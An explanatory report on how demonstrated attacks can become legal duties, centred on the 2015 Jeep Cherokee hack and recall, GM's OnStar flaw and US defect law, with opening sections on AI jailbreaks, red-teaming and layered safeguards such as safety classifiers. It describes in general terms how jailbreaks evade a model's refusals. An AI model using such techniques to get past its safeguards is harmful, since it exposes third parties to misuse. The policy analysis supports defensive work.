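# Turning demonstrated attacks into binding obligations for safety-critical AI systems

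## What is a demonstrated attack, and what can a law require in response?

A demonstrated attack, or proof of concept, is a working demonstration, usually by researchers, that someone can exploit a weakness in a system. Security researchers have demonstrated attacks on cars since 2010 and on AI models in recent years. Some of these demonstrations have had no legal consequences, but one in 2015 led to a recall of Jeeps. In June 2026, a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, led to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 being taken offline.

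### From weakness to harm

If a car's entertainment unit accepts commands over the mobile network without checking who sent them, the missing check is a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could use to make a system do what its maker did not intend. It exists from the day the car leaves the factory, whether or not anybody knows about it. If two researchers buy the car and cut its engine from a laptop on a closed track, they have a proof of concept. If a stranger does the same to a commuter on a motorway, that is exploitation in the wild, the use of a vulnerability against a real target without consent. It counts as exploitation even if the commuter reaches the hard shoulder safely. If the car crashes, the exploitation has also caused actual harm.

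An attack on an AI model can go through the same stages. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse help with breaking into computers, but it has a vulnerability: it misses some of these requests when they are worded unusually. A tester who is red-teaming the chatbot (attacking it with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do) finds such a wording and records the answer, which makes the jailbreak a proof of concept. A criminal who uses it to plan a real break-in is exploiting the vulnerability in the wild, and the hospital that loses its patient records suffers the harm. Unlike the commuter, who owns the car under attack, the hospital may never have used the chatbot, and the attacker is one of the chatbot's own users, so a developer can find a jailbreak in its logs and still not know whether anyone was harmed.

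Jailbreaks also differ in reach, from those that produce one narrow output to universal jailbreaks that unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The industry has no common standard for how severe a jailbreak is. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic has proposed one, a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4 whose criteria include how much capability a jailbreak unlocks and how broadly.

Public bodies draw similar but not identical lines. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect, which is sometimes only to show that the vulnerability exists. A researcher's demonstration and a criminal's attack can therefore use identical code and differ in permission and intent. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, applies that test in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known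 Exploited Vulnerabilities*, which does not count security research or proofs of concept as active exploitation. It does count failed attacks, including those on a honeypot, a decoy computer with no real data to steal. CISA concedes that publishing a proof of concept can make exploitation more likely, but publication alone does not show that an attack has happened or will happen.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software products, defines an "exploitable vulnerability" as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". This category falls between a plain vulnerability and an actively exploited one. A proof of concept is evidence that a vulnerability is exploitable, and the strength of that evidence depends on the test. An attack that works from another city on an unmodified car comes close to proving exploitability,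 while one that requires a dismantled dashboard and a day alone with the vehicle is more open to dispute.

### How a flaw in the entertainment unit can reach the brakes

Small computers called electronic control units (ECUs) run almost everything in a modern car. Regulators estimated that a typical car had around 50 ECUs in 2009 and between 70 and 100 by 2014, according to *Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Connecting them all with separate cables would take a great deal of wiring, so carmakers put them on shared networks. The most common is the controller area network (CAN), which dates from 1985.

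CAN's designers wanted messages to arrive quickly and reliably, but they included no way to verify the sender. Every ECU on the network receives every message and can send messages under another ECU's identifier, as *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) explains. The entertainment and communications units also connect to the outside world through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, mobile data and USB sockets. An attacker who takes over one of those units may be able to use the shared network to send the brakes or steering a message that they accept as genuine.

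Whether an attack works remotely also matters. An attack through the diagnostic port, the socket that mechanics use, generally requires someone to get into the car, so it threatens one vehicle at a time. A wireless attack could in theory reach many vehicles at once, and 23 of the 32 industry stakeholders GAO interviewed said remote attacks were the most worrying for passenger safety.

The obvious remedy is to put the brakes and the stereo on separate networks. Some carmakers do this, and 22 of GAO's 32 interviewees recommended it as far as possible. Some of them added that complete separation is often impractical because the two need to exchange a few messages. For example, a stereo that gets louder as the car speeds up needs to receive the car's speed. Newer designs allow a cleaner split. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) describes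 a network with separate secure zones, in which the entertainment system cannot send messages to the brakes because no channel runs in that direction.

GAO's interviewees said that carmakers cannot add many of these protections, such as message encryption and authentication, to cars already on the road, and that designing and producing a new vehicle takes about five years. A legal deadline of a few weeks can therefore produce a patch that closes the attacker's way in, but not a new architecture. CERT/CC's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) calls patching flaws as they turn up "necessary but insufficient" and also recommends isolating safety-critical systems or carefully limiting access to them.

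### How a developer protects a hosted AI model

A hosted AI model runs on servers that its developer controls. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers, but never hold a copy of the model. The developer can therefore intervene at several points, and Anthropic's published accounts of Claude Fable 5 describe the usual ones.

The developer first trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check the model's inputs and outputs during a conversation and block those they classify as harmful. Access controls limit who can use the model or some of its abilities. Through monitoring, the developer searches past use for patterns of misuse. Anthropic calls this combination "defense in depth" and accepts that each layer is imperfect on its own. A tester who jailbreaks the model alone, with the classifiers switched off, has therefore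 proved less than one who jailbreaks the service that the public uses.

Widening a classifier's "safety margin", Anthropic's term for the band of harmless or low-risk requests it blocks as a precaution, gives more assurance against harmful outcomes but turns away more people with legitimate questions. The company set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for its other models. When a biology question trips the classifier, the service switches the user to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed the safeguards in August 2026 so that this happened about 85% less often in its tests. A developer can tighten or loosen safeguards centrally for all users of a service, whereas a carmaker cannot do the same for vehicles that need a visit to a dealer.

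### What a law can demand after a finding

Remediation after a finding means removing the flaw or reducing its risk by repairing the system, adding a safeguard, restricting the system's use or withdrawing it. A law can also require less than remediation. The table lists five duties from lightest to heaviest, with examples from the Cyber Resilience Act, which contains some form of each.

| Duty | What the maker owes | Example from the Cyber Resilience Act |
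|---|---|---|
| Report | Tell a public authority | An early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available |
| Assess | Work out how serious the risk is and record the reasoning | A written risk assessment, with updates as appropriate while the maker supports the product |
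| Fix by a deadline | Remove the flaw or reduce its risk in a set time | Effective handling of vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if shorter; "immediately" where the product breaches the Act's security requirements |
| Warn users | Tell people about the risk and what they can do | Notice to affected users of an actively exploited vulnerability, with protective steps where necessary |
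| Withdraw | Stop supplying the product, or take it back | Withdrawal or recall, where appropriate, of a product that breaches the security requirements |

The duties are only roughly in order of burden, and a finding need not trigger them in sequence. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a researcher's proof of concept does not start the 24-hour reporting deadline, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw (severe security incidents start a similar deadline), but the manufacturer must still handle the vulnerability. A demonstration can therefore trigger the heavier duty to fix a flaw without triggering the lighter duty to report it. The Act sets reporting deadlines in hours but does not specify a number of days for a repair.

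A warning issued before a repair exists lets users stop using the product or disconnect it, but it may also help an attacker. The Act leaves it to the maker to warn users first. If the maker does not do so in time, the national computer-security team that received the report may warn them itself, where it considers this proportionate and necessary.

A legislature also has to decide whether a temporary fix is enough. CISA uses "mitigation" to mean a temporary measure that prevents exploitation, and advises users to move from a workaround to the official patch once it is available. If a law requires the maker only to "address" a flaw, the maker may leave the temporary fix in place permanently.

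### Recall and type approval

In US vehicle law, a recall is a legally supervised duty to notify owners of a defect and remedy it free of charge. The manufacturer may repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price, and most owners get their car back. The duty arises when a vehicle breaches a federal safety standard or has a safety-related defect. *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes such a defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable safety risk and may exist in other vehicles designed or built the same way. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. When one refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, and if the manufacturer challenges the order in court, NHTSA must prove that the defect exists and is related to safety.

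Type approval, the official approval a vehicle model must have before it may be sold, comes earlier. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a public authority certifies that the vehicle type meets the technical and administrative requirements. The United States has no such step for cars. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal standards, and the regulator buys vehicles on sale to the public and tests them, as NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* describes. A review for the European Commission found no support for copying the American system, on the view that it creates more uncertainty, needs many more checks after sale and carries a higher risk of litigation.

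For security flaws, pre-sale approval and recall each cover a gap in the other. An approval authority has its greatest leverage before the first sale, when it can withhold the certificate, but it can test only against requirements that exist at the time, and researchers may find a new kind of attack years later. A recall can address that attack, though only after the flawed cars have been sold. NHTSA (2016) took the position, in proposed guidance, that it can pursue a defect in a new technology whether or not any federal standard covers that technology.

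Europe therefore uses both. A manufacturer whose vehicle does not conform must immediately correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and inform the authority that approved it. In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, and recall brings back products that customers already have. The developer of a hosted AI model does both by switching it off. According to EUbusiness, only the country that had granted an approval could act on a fault before the 2018 regulation. All national authorities and the Commission now check vehicles already on the market.

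### Four questions for any scheme

Any scheme that turns demonstrations into duties has to answer these questions:

1. Who may test the product and report a flaw?
2. What finding counts as the trigger, the event that makes a legal duty apply?
3. What must the maker do, and by when?
4. Who checks the fix?

A researcher with the money and skill to test a car can buy one without asking the manufacturer, but testing a hosted AI model requires an account that the developer can close. The law can narrow this difference by giving outsiders rights. The European Union, for example, requires carmakers to supply the data that qualified third parties need to repeat approval tests. Reporting a flaw tends to be open to more people than testing for one. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, anyone may notify the European authorities of a vulnerability without taking on extra obligations. In the United States,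 anyone may petition NHTSA to open a defect investigation, and the agency must publish its reasons if it refuses. Many researchers first report a flaw privately to the maker and publish it after a fix or an agreed deadline, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

Whether a demonstrated attack has any legal effect depends on what triggers the law. The trigger could be the existence of a flaw, proof that someone can exploit it in practice, evidence that someone has, or an injury. An early trigger protects people before they are hurt, but it also obliges makers to work on flaws that no attacker would have used. Waiting for an attack or injury spares makers that work but leaves the first victims unprotected.

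The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines in the Cyber Resilience Act bind the manufacturer, whereas NHTSA's deadlines are targets for the agency's own work. NHTSA aims to resolve a defect petition within four months, a preliminary evaluation within eight and an engineering analysis within 18. Unless the manufacturer acts sooner, the cars stay on the road unchanged during that time.

Makers have an interest in finding that their own repairs work, so vehicle law gives part of the checking to others. NHTSA monitors whether a recall remedy is adequate and how many vehicles have received it, and can open a new investigation that widens the recall or changes the remedy. When the European Commission hires a laboratory to test vehicles for compliance, it must choose a different one from the laboratory that ran the original approval test. Checkers must also decide whether to count vulnerable products or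 vulnerable instances of them, a distinction CERT/CC makes. A carmaker may have repaired the product on the day it releases a patch, but each car remains open to attack until someone installs the patch. With a hosted model, that delay nearly disappears, and the harder task is to find out whether the new safeguard also stops attacks worded differently from the one in the report.

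## How did the 2015 Jeep demonstration lead to a recall?

In July 2015 FCA US, Fiat Chrysler's American arm, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the mobile phone network. According to Fox News' *Is OnStar still susceptible to remote hack attacks*, it was the first hacking-related recall. University researchers had done much the same thing to a General Motors (GM) car five years earlier and had told both GM and NHTSA. GM issued no recall and did not fully protect its vehicles until early 2015.

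### The car studies of 2010 and 2011

In 2010 Karl Koscher and colleagues, from the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, published experiments on a complete car. Once connected to its internal network, they could control the engine and lights, and apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. Critics replied that an attacker would need physical access to the car to plug in a device, and that anyone with that access could simply cut the brake lines.

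A year later, the same team called the objection "justifiable" and tested whether an attacker could compromise a car without touching it (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, 2011). They sorted the routes by how near the attacker must come. Some attacks use an object that somebody else connects or plays, such as a mechanic's diagnostic tool or a music disc. Others use short-range wireless links such as Bluetooth, or long-range ones such as the car's mobile phone connection.

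The team found exploitable flaws in every group, and each flaw let the researchers control the car's systems. In one test, two cars more than 1,000 miles apart responded to a single command. For safety, the command only made their audio systems chime. In another test, the researchers remotely unlocked and started their own car so that an accomplice could get in and drive it.

Checkoway and colleagues also explained why a carmaker might be slow to repair such flaws. Nearly all of them lay where one company's code interacted with another's. Carmakers bought finished electronic parts from suppliers, who often withheld the source code, so carmakers had trouble finding weaknesses that appeared only when they put the parts together. The researchers did not name the car they tested. They wrote that they had informed the relevant companies and government bodies, and that they expected the makers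 to fix many of the flaws soon, if they had not already done so.

### Five years to fix OnStar

GM took almost five years to fix a long-range attack on the 2009 Chevrolet Impala that ran through OnStar, its built-in communications service, Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in September 2015. The researchers had disclosed the attack to GM and NHTSA in the spring of 2010 and had shared their code only with GM. GM corrected the flaws in later versions of OnStar, but the eighth-generation units already on the road remained vulnerable. Stephen Checkoway estimated that several million vehicles were exposed.

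GM first tried to stop the attack in 2011 by having its mobile carrier, Verizon, block connections from OnStar units to any server GM had not approved. The researchers soon found that the block failed about once in every 10 or 12 times they restarted the car, and they warned GM, which says it adjusted the block. They still repeated the attack for a television documentary in 2012 and for *60 Minutes* in late 2014. In November 2014 GM began sending new software over the mobile network to millions of vehicles without announcing it, and by early 2015 the software had closed this route of attack.

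Jeff Massimilla, GM's chief product cybersecurity officer, told Greenberg that the company was not organised to deal with such a problem in 2010, and that the old OnStar units were not designed to receive remote updates. The researchers largely accepted this. UW CSE (2015), the University of Washington's computer science department, attributed the delay less to negligence than to the industry being unprepared. The researchers had also assumed that GM could repair the units only one by one at dealerships, which would probably have meant a recall.

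Owners could not tell whether GM had fixed the flaw. In July 2015, Fox News found no OnStar recall and no service bulletin addressing it for the 2009 Impala. A GM spokeswoman said only that the vulnerabilities "have been, and continue to be, addressed", and did not answer when asked whether GM would confirm a complete fix. By then, NHTSA had known about the attack for five years.

### Two more cars and the objection about physical access

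In 2013, Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security company IOActive, went back to wired attacks. They connected a laptop to the data ports of a 2010 Toyota Prius and a 2010 Ford Escape. According to GBH (2015), they could jerk the Prius's steering wheel and disable the Escape's brakes.

The carmakers discounted Miller and Valasek's earlier work because the two researchers had needed to be in the car. They "blew us off", Miller said in Scientific American's *Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, so he and Valasek decided to show that they could attack a car remotely. Checkoway and colleagues had already done so in 2011, but they hadn't named the manufacturer, so no company had to answer for the result in public. Miller and Valasek chose a Jeep Cherokee that Miller owned, and disclosed the make and model.

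### What FCA US knew before July 2015

FCA US had found the weakness before the two researchers reported it. In January 2014 an outside firm ran a penetration test, a form of red-teaming, on the company's Uconnect entertainment and communications system. According to the chronology that FCA US (2015) later gave NHTSA, the test showed that certain radios had a communications port left open by mistake. The radios accepted commands through it without checking who sent them, and their firewalls let outside devices in by default.

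The supplier, Harman, began work on improvements at once. From July 2014, new 2015-model vehicles left the factory with the port closed and a stronger firewall. Further changes to protect against attacks over short-range wireless went into production in January and July 2015. Owners of 2013 and 2014 vehicles received none of these improvements until July 2015, when FCA US combined them all in one release.

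FCA US did not explain in its chronology why it made those owners wait a year longer than new buyers. It may have wanted to issue a single complete update, since the last short-range changes were not ready until that month. It did not warn the owners while they waited.

Miller told the Associated Press that he and Valasek first informed the company of their research in October 2014 (Durbin, 2015, *Fiat Chrysler says it has a software fix to prevent hacking*). They also told the company they planned to present it at Black Hat, a security conference, the following August. The US government's advisory on the flaw, ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, credits them with coordinating with FCA US for nearly nine months before going public.

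### Ten days in July

On 14 July 2015, FCA US's Vehicle Regulations Committee, the internal body that decides on recalls, approved free software updates under an extended warranty, with letters and emails to owners. On 15 July, the company told NHTSA's research and defect-investigation staff on a conference call that it intended to issue a technical service bulletin, which is a notice to dealers about a repair and carries none of the legal duties of a recall.

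The update came out on 16 July. In its press release, FCA US (2015) offered customers "improved vehicle electronic security" along with some convenience features, and compared the update to one for a smartphone. The release mentioned a risk of unauthorised access to vehicle systems, but not that anyone had controlled a car remotely. *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* (Levin, 2015) pointed out that the notice to owners also left this out. An owner who read either text had little reason to install the update quickly. On 17 July, FCA US gave NHTSA further technical details in a second call.

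NHTSA received Miller and Valasek's report on 20 July. The next day, *Wired* published Greenberg's account of driving the Jeep on a motorway near St Louis while the two researchers operated its controls from miles away. They cut the transmission as he drove, and in a separate test later they disabled the brakes, which left the Jeep in a ditch. Also on 21 July, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation asked FCA US to turn its update campaign into a safety recall.

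FCA US wrote in its chronology that NHTSA made this request even though the carrier had confirmed the closure of remote access. The company's own dates do not bear this out. The carrier, Sprint, finished testing its block in a single market on 22 July and extended it to the whole country on 23 July, so most of the vehicles were still reachable when NHTSA asked for the recall. (In its recall report FCA US dates the block to 22 July.)

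On 22 July, FCA US was still offering only the update. In *Unhacking the hacked Jeep® SUV* (2015), it told customers they could install the update themselves in 30 to 45 minutes or have a dealer do it for free. The vehicles listed were almost all 2013 and 2014 models. The offer then covered 471,000 vehicles (Krisher, 2015, *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking*).

When the committee met again on 23 July, it decided that the vulnerability was not a "Defect" under the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, but decided to conduct a safety recall anyway, "in cooperation with NHTSA" and out of caution. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015) covers 1,416,376 vehicles and lists the estimated percentage with the defect as 0. The next day, FCA US's *Unhacking the hack* (2015) stated publicly, "There is no defect", and another company statement implied that hacking a vehicle without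 permission was a crime. Because the company agreed to the recall, NHTSA never had to prove in court that the vulnerability was a defect.

FCA US's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) repeats that the company had made no finding of a defect. In a letter to some owners, FCA wrote that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists" in their vehicles. But US rules on recall notices prescribe that wording, so the letter is weak evidence that the company had changed its position.

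On 3 August the company confirmed that some Jeep Renegades had one of the affected radios, and on 11 August it submitted a smaller recall, 15V-508, for 7,810 of them. In the chronology for that recall, FCA US (2015) noted that Sprint's block had already covered the Renegades before the company knew they needed it.

### A block on the network and a repair to the car

Sprint's block stopped traffic on its network from reaching the open port. It took effect across the country within a day or so, and owners did not have to do anything or even know about it. But it did not change the software in the car. ICS-CERT advised that nobody could exploit the flaw remotely any longer, but that the system itself was "still vulnerable until patched".

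The software update stopped the radio from accepting outside commands by default and made its firewall refuse access unless a rule allowed it. This also protected against attacks from nearby, which the block on the mobile network could not stop. FCA US estimated that after the block an attacker would have to be within about 30 metres, and that only the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to the car's Wi-Fi hotspot were still at risk. The update's weakness was that someone had to download it, plug in the USB drive that FCA US posted to owners under the recall, or take the vehicle to a dealer.

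GM's experience with Verizon shows why a regulator might not accept the network block alone. GM had also relied on a carrier to keep attackers away from unrepaired cars, and the researchers got through repeatedly over more than three years. Yoshi Kohno, who led the University of Washington's part of that work, compared a network block to a moat and a software repair to a stronger castle wall. He told Fox News that it was generally best to have both, in case one failed.

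FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) gives the number of vehicles repaired at seven dates. The total includes vehicles that inspection found to need no repair and those returned to inventory.

| Date of report | Vehicles remedied | Vehicles recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2015 | 537,305 | 1,416,376 | 37.9% |
| 29 January 2016 | 967,732 | 1,416,376 | 68.3% |
| 29 April 2016 | 1,058,533 | 1,416,709 | 74.7% |
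| 20 July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 1,416,709 | 80.1% |
| 21 October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 1,416,709 | 96.0% |
| 24 January 2017 | 1,391,145 | 1,416,709 | 98.2% |
| 19 July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 1,416,832 | 98.6% |

In the first report, three months after the recall began, more than 60% of the vehicles still had no confirmed repair. Their owners depended on Sprint for protection against remote attacks. Repairs slowed through the first half of 2016, as one might expect once the more attentive owners had acted. The total number of confirmed repairs then jumped by about 225,000 between the July and October reports.

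Remote updating may explain the jump. In the letter that mentions a defect, FCA told owners of certain 2014 Jeep Grand Cherokees that it had already reprogrammed their radios over the air and that they did not need to see a dealer. The letter is undated, so the link is a guess. If it is right, FCA reached many of the remaining vehicles because it no longer needed their owners to act. In July 2015, Levin wrote that carmakers could not yet send updates wirelessly, although GM had just done so for OnStar.

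### Inquiry RQ15-004

On 24 July 2015, NHTSA opened a recall query, a follow-up investigation of a recall. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the opening document for inquiry RQ15-004, the agency planned to check how many vehicles and which models were affected, how well the remedy worked, and whether the recalled vehicles had other security flaws. It also planned to ask Harman whether other carmakers used similar radios.

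In September NHTSA (2015) demanded extensive information from FCA US, including every final report from penetration tests on the vehicles. The demand covered tests run after production started but before the recall, a description that fits the January 2014 test. NHTSA also asked how the company had assessed security risks in the original design and in the remedies, and whether the vehicles could detect an attack or record evidence of one. FCA US had until 6 November to answer or face civil penalties of up to $7,000 a day, capped at $17.35 million. A service bulletin alone would not have brought a comparable audit, although NHTSA can investigate without a recall.

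NHTSA closed the inquiry on 5 January 2016 after finding that the units Harman had sold to other carmakers were not vulnerable, according to SC Media's *NHTSA closes investigation into Fiat Chrysler vehicle hack*. The agency's closing summary, reproduced on CarComplaints in *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, says that owners suspected hacking in 30 complaints or field reports, 29 from FCA US's records and one from NHTSA's own, but that the agency could not confirm any hacks.

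Twenty-six of the 30 reports arrived after the *Wired* article. Most concerned the radio, the navigation or the air conditioning. Three owners reported engine stalls and one reported sudden acceleration, but nobody described the steering and braking effects that Miller and Valasek had demonstrated. The timing suggests that the article led drivers to blame hackers for ordinary faults, though it could also have led them to report problems they would otherwise have ignored.

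FCA US had told NHTSA in both July and August that it knew of no related complaints. The later count need not contradict this, because in its September letter NHTSA asked for anything that "may relate" to unauthorised access, a much broader category. The absence of confirmed hacks also does not prove that there were none. Miller had told Durbin that carmakers could not detect an attack in progress.

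An outside security evaluation found vulnerabilities that either Sprint or a further software update then fixed. NHTSA concluded that the remedies appeared to have removed the weaknesses. The agency also accepted that the company's other radios, which had neither built-in mobile access nor short-range wireless, did not share the flaw.

### What publicity added

FCA US had known about the open port for 18 months when the *Wired* article appeared. The company had released the software update five days earlier, so the article cannot have caused it, but the prospect of publicity may have. The researchers had told FCA US that they would present their work in August, and the company released the update about three weeks before the conference. Miller told Scientific American that the planned talk was why everything was "coming to a head". In its chronology, FCA US does not mention the conference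 and describes the release as a routine product improvement, which is also consistent with the dates.

The evidence that the demonstration led to the recall is better. FCA US told NHTSA's staff about the flaw in calls on 15 and 17 July, and the company recorded no request for a recall on either call. NHTSA requested one on 21 July, the day the article came out and a day after the agency received the researchers' report. The report and the article came too close together to separate the effect of the technical evidence from that of the headlines. But NHTSA had little else to act on. When it opened its inquiry on 24 July, it listed no complaints, crashes or injuries. It listed only one item, under "other", for the public demonstration and the report that documented it.

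Moving from a service bulletin to a recall gave FCA US new obligations. The company now had to mail every owner a USB drive and report its progress to NHTSA each quarter. The number of vehicles covered also rose from 471,000 to about 1.4 million, mainly because the recall included 2015 models that had left the factory with only some of the improvements. FCA US said that a recall would make more owners aware of the update and speed up its spread. That effect is hard to measure because the company declined to tell Levin how many owners had received the original update.

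Greenberg drew a broader lesson about publicity from the contrast with OnStar, where researchers had kept the maker's name secret and millions of cars had stayed exposed for years. Miller agreed, saying that he and Valasek had staged "this big to-do" because the academics' quieter approach had not had the effect they wanted. Greenberg was not a neutral judge of publicity, since he had driven the Jeep and written the article, but the OnStar case partly supports him. NHTSA knew about that attack from 2010, so a private report to the regulator was not enough to produce a recall.

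The two cases differ in the companies' ability to respond as well as in publicity, which limits the comparison. Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego team, argued that naming GM in 2010 could have done harm because criminals might have rebuilt the attack while the company had no way to stop it. Carmakers and regulators were new to the problem then. By 2015, FCA US had a tested repair ready to send out. When Savage's team revealed another car attack in August 2015, it named every company involved this time. He told Greenberg that carmakers now lacked "resources and will" rather than knowledge.

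BMW's case from early 2015 suggests that publicity alone does not lead to a recall. The company announced that a flaw in 2.2 million vehicles could let an outsider unlock the doors and operate the climate and entertainment systems. It fixed the flaw with an over-the-air update, and no recall followed. But that attack did not reach the brakes or steering, and BMW could repair the cars without their owners' help. The flaw in FCA US's vehicles was more dangerous and slower to repair.

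### How much was NHTSA's leverage?

FCA US was in a poor position to refuse NHTSA anything that month, because the agency was pursuing it for failing to properly carry out 23 earlier recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles. Scientific American reported that the company received a $105 million civil penalty, the largest NHTSA had ever imposed, along with federal oversight and an order to buy back some defective vehicles. Scientific American places that order shortly before the Jeep recall, but Krisher, writing on 24 July, described the penalties as something the company still faced. On Krisher's account, FCA US decided on the Jeep recall before it knew what the penalties would be.

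Krisher also reported, from the company's filings, that the wider recall came at the regulators' urging. FCA US gave a different public account, saying that it had "proactively opened a dialogue with NHTSA" and then chosen a recall out of caution. The company did contact NHTSA first, on 15 July, but it proposed a service bulletin then, not a recall.

None of these documents shows that NHTSA used the pending penalties as a threat, or that FCA US's committee discussed them. The company had another reason to agree to the recall, because it cost relatively little. FCA US had already written the software and promised it free to the owners it then considered affected, so the recall mainly added more vehicles, the USB drives and postage. By denying that there was a defect, the company also avoided conceding the legal point for future cases. A carmaker in good standing might have agreed for the same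 reasons, though one facing an expensive hardware replacement might well have made NHTSA prove its case.

NHTSA said at the time that the earlier recall "sets an important precedent" for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and the Renegade recall was the first sign that it had. FCA US filed the Renegade recall eight days after confirming that the vehicles were affected, even though there had been no new demonstration and the carrier's block was already in place. However, Justia's *Jeep Renegade 2015* (2015) lists NHTSA's defects office as the initiator, and the company was by then under oversight as part of its penalty.

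## Can a flaw be a legal safety defect before anyone is hurt?

FCA US recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in 2015 while denying that they had a defect, so no court had to decide whether a flaw that only researchers have exploited counts as a defect. In the 1970s, US courts held that a carmaker may have to act on a dangerous defect even if it is likely to injure hardly anyone, but in those cases parts had already broken on the road. NHTSA argues that it can act before parts break, provided it knows what is wrong with the car.

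### The two steps of the Safety Act test

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act), the first step is to determine whether a vehicle has a defect, and the second is to determine whether the defect relates to safety. A defect can be in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. It relates to safety if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury when accidents happen. A radio that keeps going silent may be defective, but the Act does not require a recall for it. NHTSA explained in guidance proposed in April 2016 that the first step has generally been based on how often a part has failed, while the second is based on the harm the defect may cause in the future.

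The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, worked out both steps in three disputes with General Motors. The first, known as *Wheels*, concerned an optional wheel on about 200,000 pickup trucks. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 wheel failures. GM blamed the owners for overloading their trucks, for example with heavy campers. The court held in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975) that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation. Normal operation includes misuse the maker can reasonably foresee, such as some overloading, but failures from age and wear don't count. If a part should last as long as the vehicle, the government need not show why it failed. The maker can still defend itself by proving that owners abused the vehicle in ways it could not have foreseen,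 and the court sent the case back for a trial on that point.

The dispute in *Pitman Arms* was over the second step, whether the defect posed an unreasonable risk. A pitman arm is a steering part, and in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs it could snap and leave the driver unable to steer. GM did not dispute the defect on appeal, but argued that the arms broke only in slow manoeuvres such as parking. Its expert calculated that there would be two more injuries and less than a 1% chance of a single death across the roughly 40,000 cars still in use. The trial judge found for GM, but the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977). GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these models as for those of adjacent years, arms had failed while people were driving, and a failure meant loss of control. The majority held that those undisputed facts were enough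 to prove an unreasonable risk.

Later that year, the D.C. Circuit decided *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Carburetors*. In some 1965 and 1966 Chevrolets and Buicks, a badly fitted plug could come loose and spill petrol into the engine. GM acknowledged at least 665 reports of fires. It conceded the defect but predicted at most three further injuries, because most of the plugs that were going to fail had already done so. The judges ruled against GM even assuming that this prediction was right. They wrote that with a hazard as dangerous as a sudden engine fire, even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was too many, because the Act was meant to prevent injuries "before they occur". They also noted that NHTSA had earlier decided against ordering a warning to owners in reliance on a GM forecast that proved "wholly inaccurate".

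### When a known cause replaces a record of failures

Hacking flaws do not fit these cases well. All three cases involved parts that had failed in ordinary use, whereas FCA US told regulators that it knew of no use of the Jeep flaw outside research. In its April 2016 proposal, NHTSA argued that it needs a record of failures only when the engineering cause is unknown. If the cause of a software flaw is known, the agency said, "a defect exists regardless of whether there have been any actual failures". On this view, hundreds of broken wheels are evidence of a defect even if no engineer can explain why they broke, but that kind of evidence is unnecessary when an engineer can point to a communications port that the maker left open by mistake.

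*Wheels* held that the government can prove a defect by showing failures without identifying their cause. NHTSA infers the converse, that a cause can prove a defect without failures, which goes a little further than the case does. The inference has some support in the law. Congress listed defects in construction, components and materials alongside defects in performance, and a Senate committee explained the word "defect" as an error or mistake in design, manufacture or assembly. Judge Leventhal, who wrote the *Wheels* opinion and dissented in part in *Pitman Arms*, thought that tests could reveal a systematic defect as well as road failures could. He added that, early in a car's life, proof of such a defect in a vital part would justify an order "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed".

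NHTSA also relied on Leventhal's opinion for the rule that a systematic defect is on its face an unreasonable risk. It did not mention that the passage comes from a partial dissent, or that Leventhal would have let the maker rebut the presumption. These omissions are less serious because the majority agreed with much of his opinion and was harder on GM than he was.

The second step is harder for the agency. In *Carburetors*, nobody disputed that some of the cars would catch fire in the future. A carmaker accused of selling a hackable car can reply that an attack may never happen, and that an attack is a crime, whereas the overloading in *Wheels* was ordinary carelessness by owners. NHTSA's proposed answer was that it is foreseeable that hackers will try to exploit a vulnerability, even if there is no evidence yet that they have.

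### Five factors, applied to the Jeep

NHTSA proposed to estimate the probability of a malicious attack from several factors, including the five in the table. A confirmed attack could add weight, but the agency could find the probability high enough without one. It did not score the factors or rank them by importance. It published them about eight months after the Jeep recall, so they played no part in that decision. The table applies them to the flaw as it stood on 21 July 2015, the day NHTSA asked for the recall.

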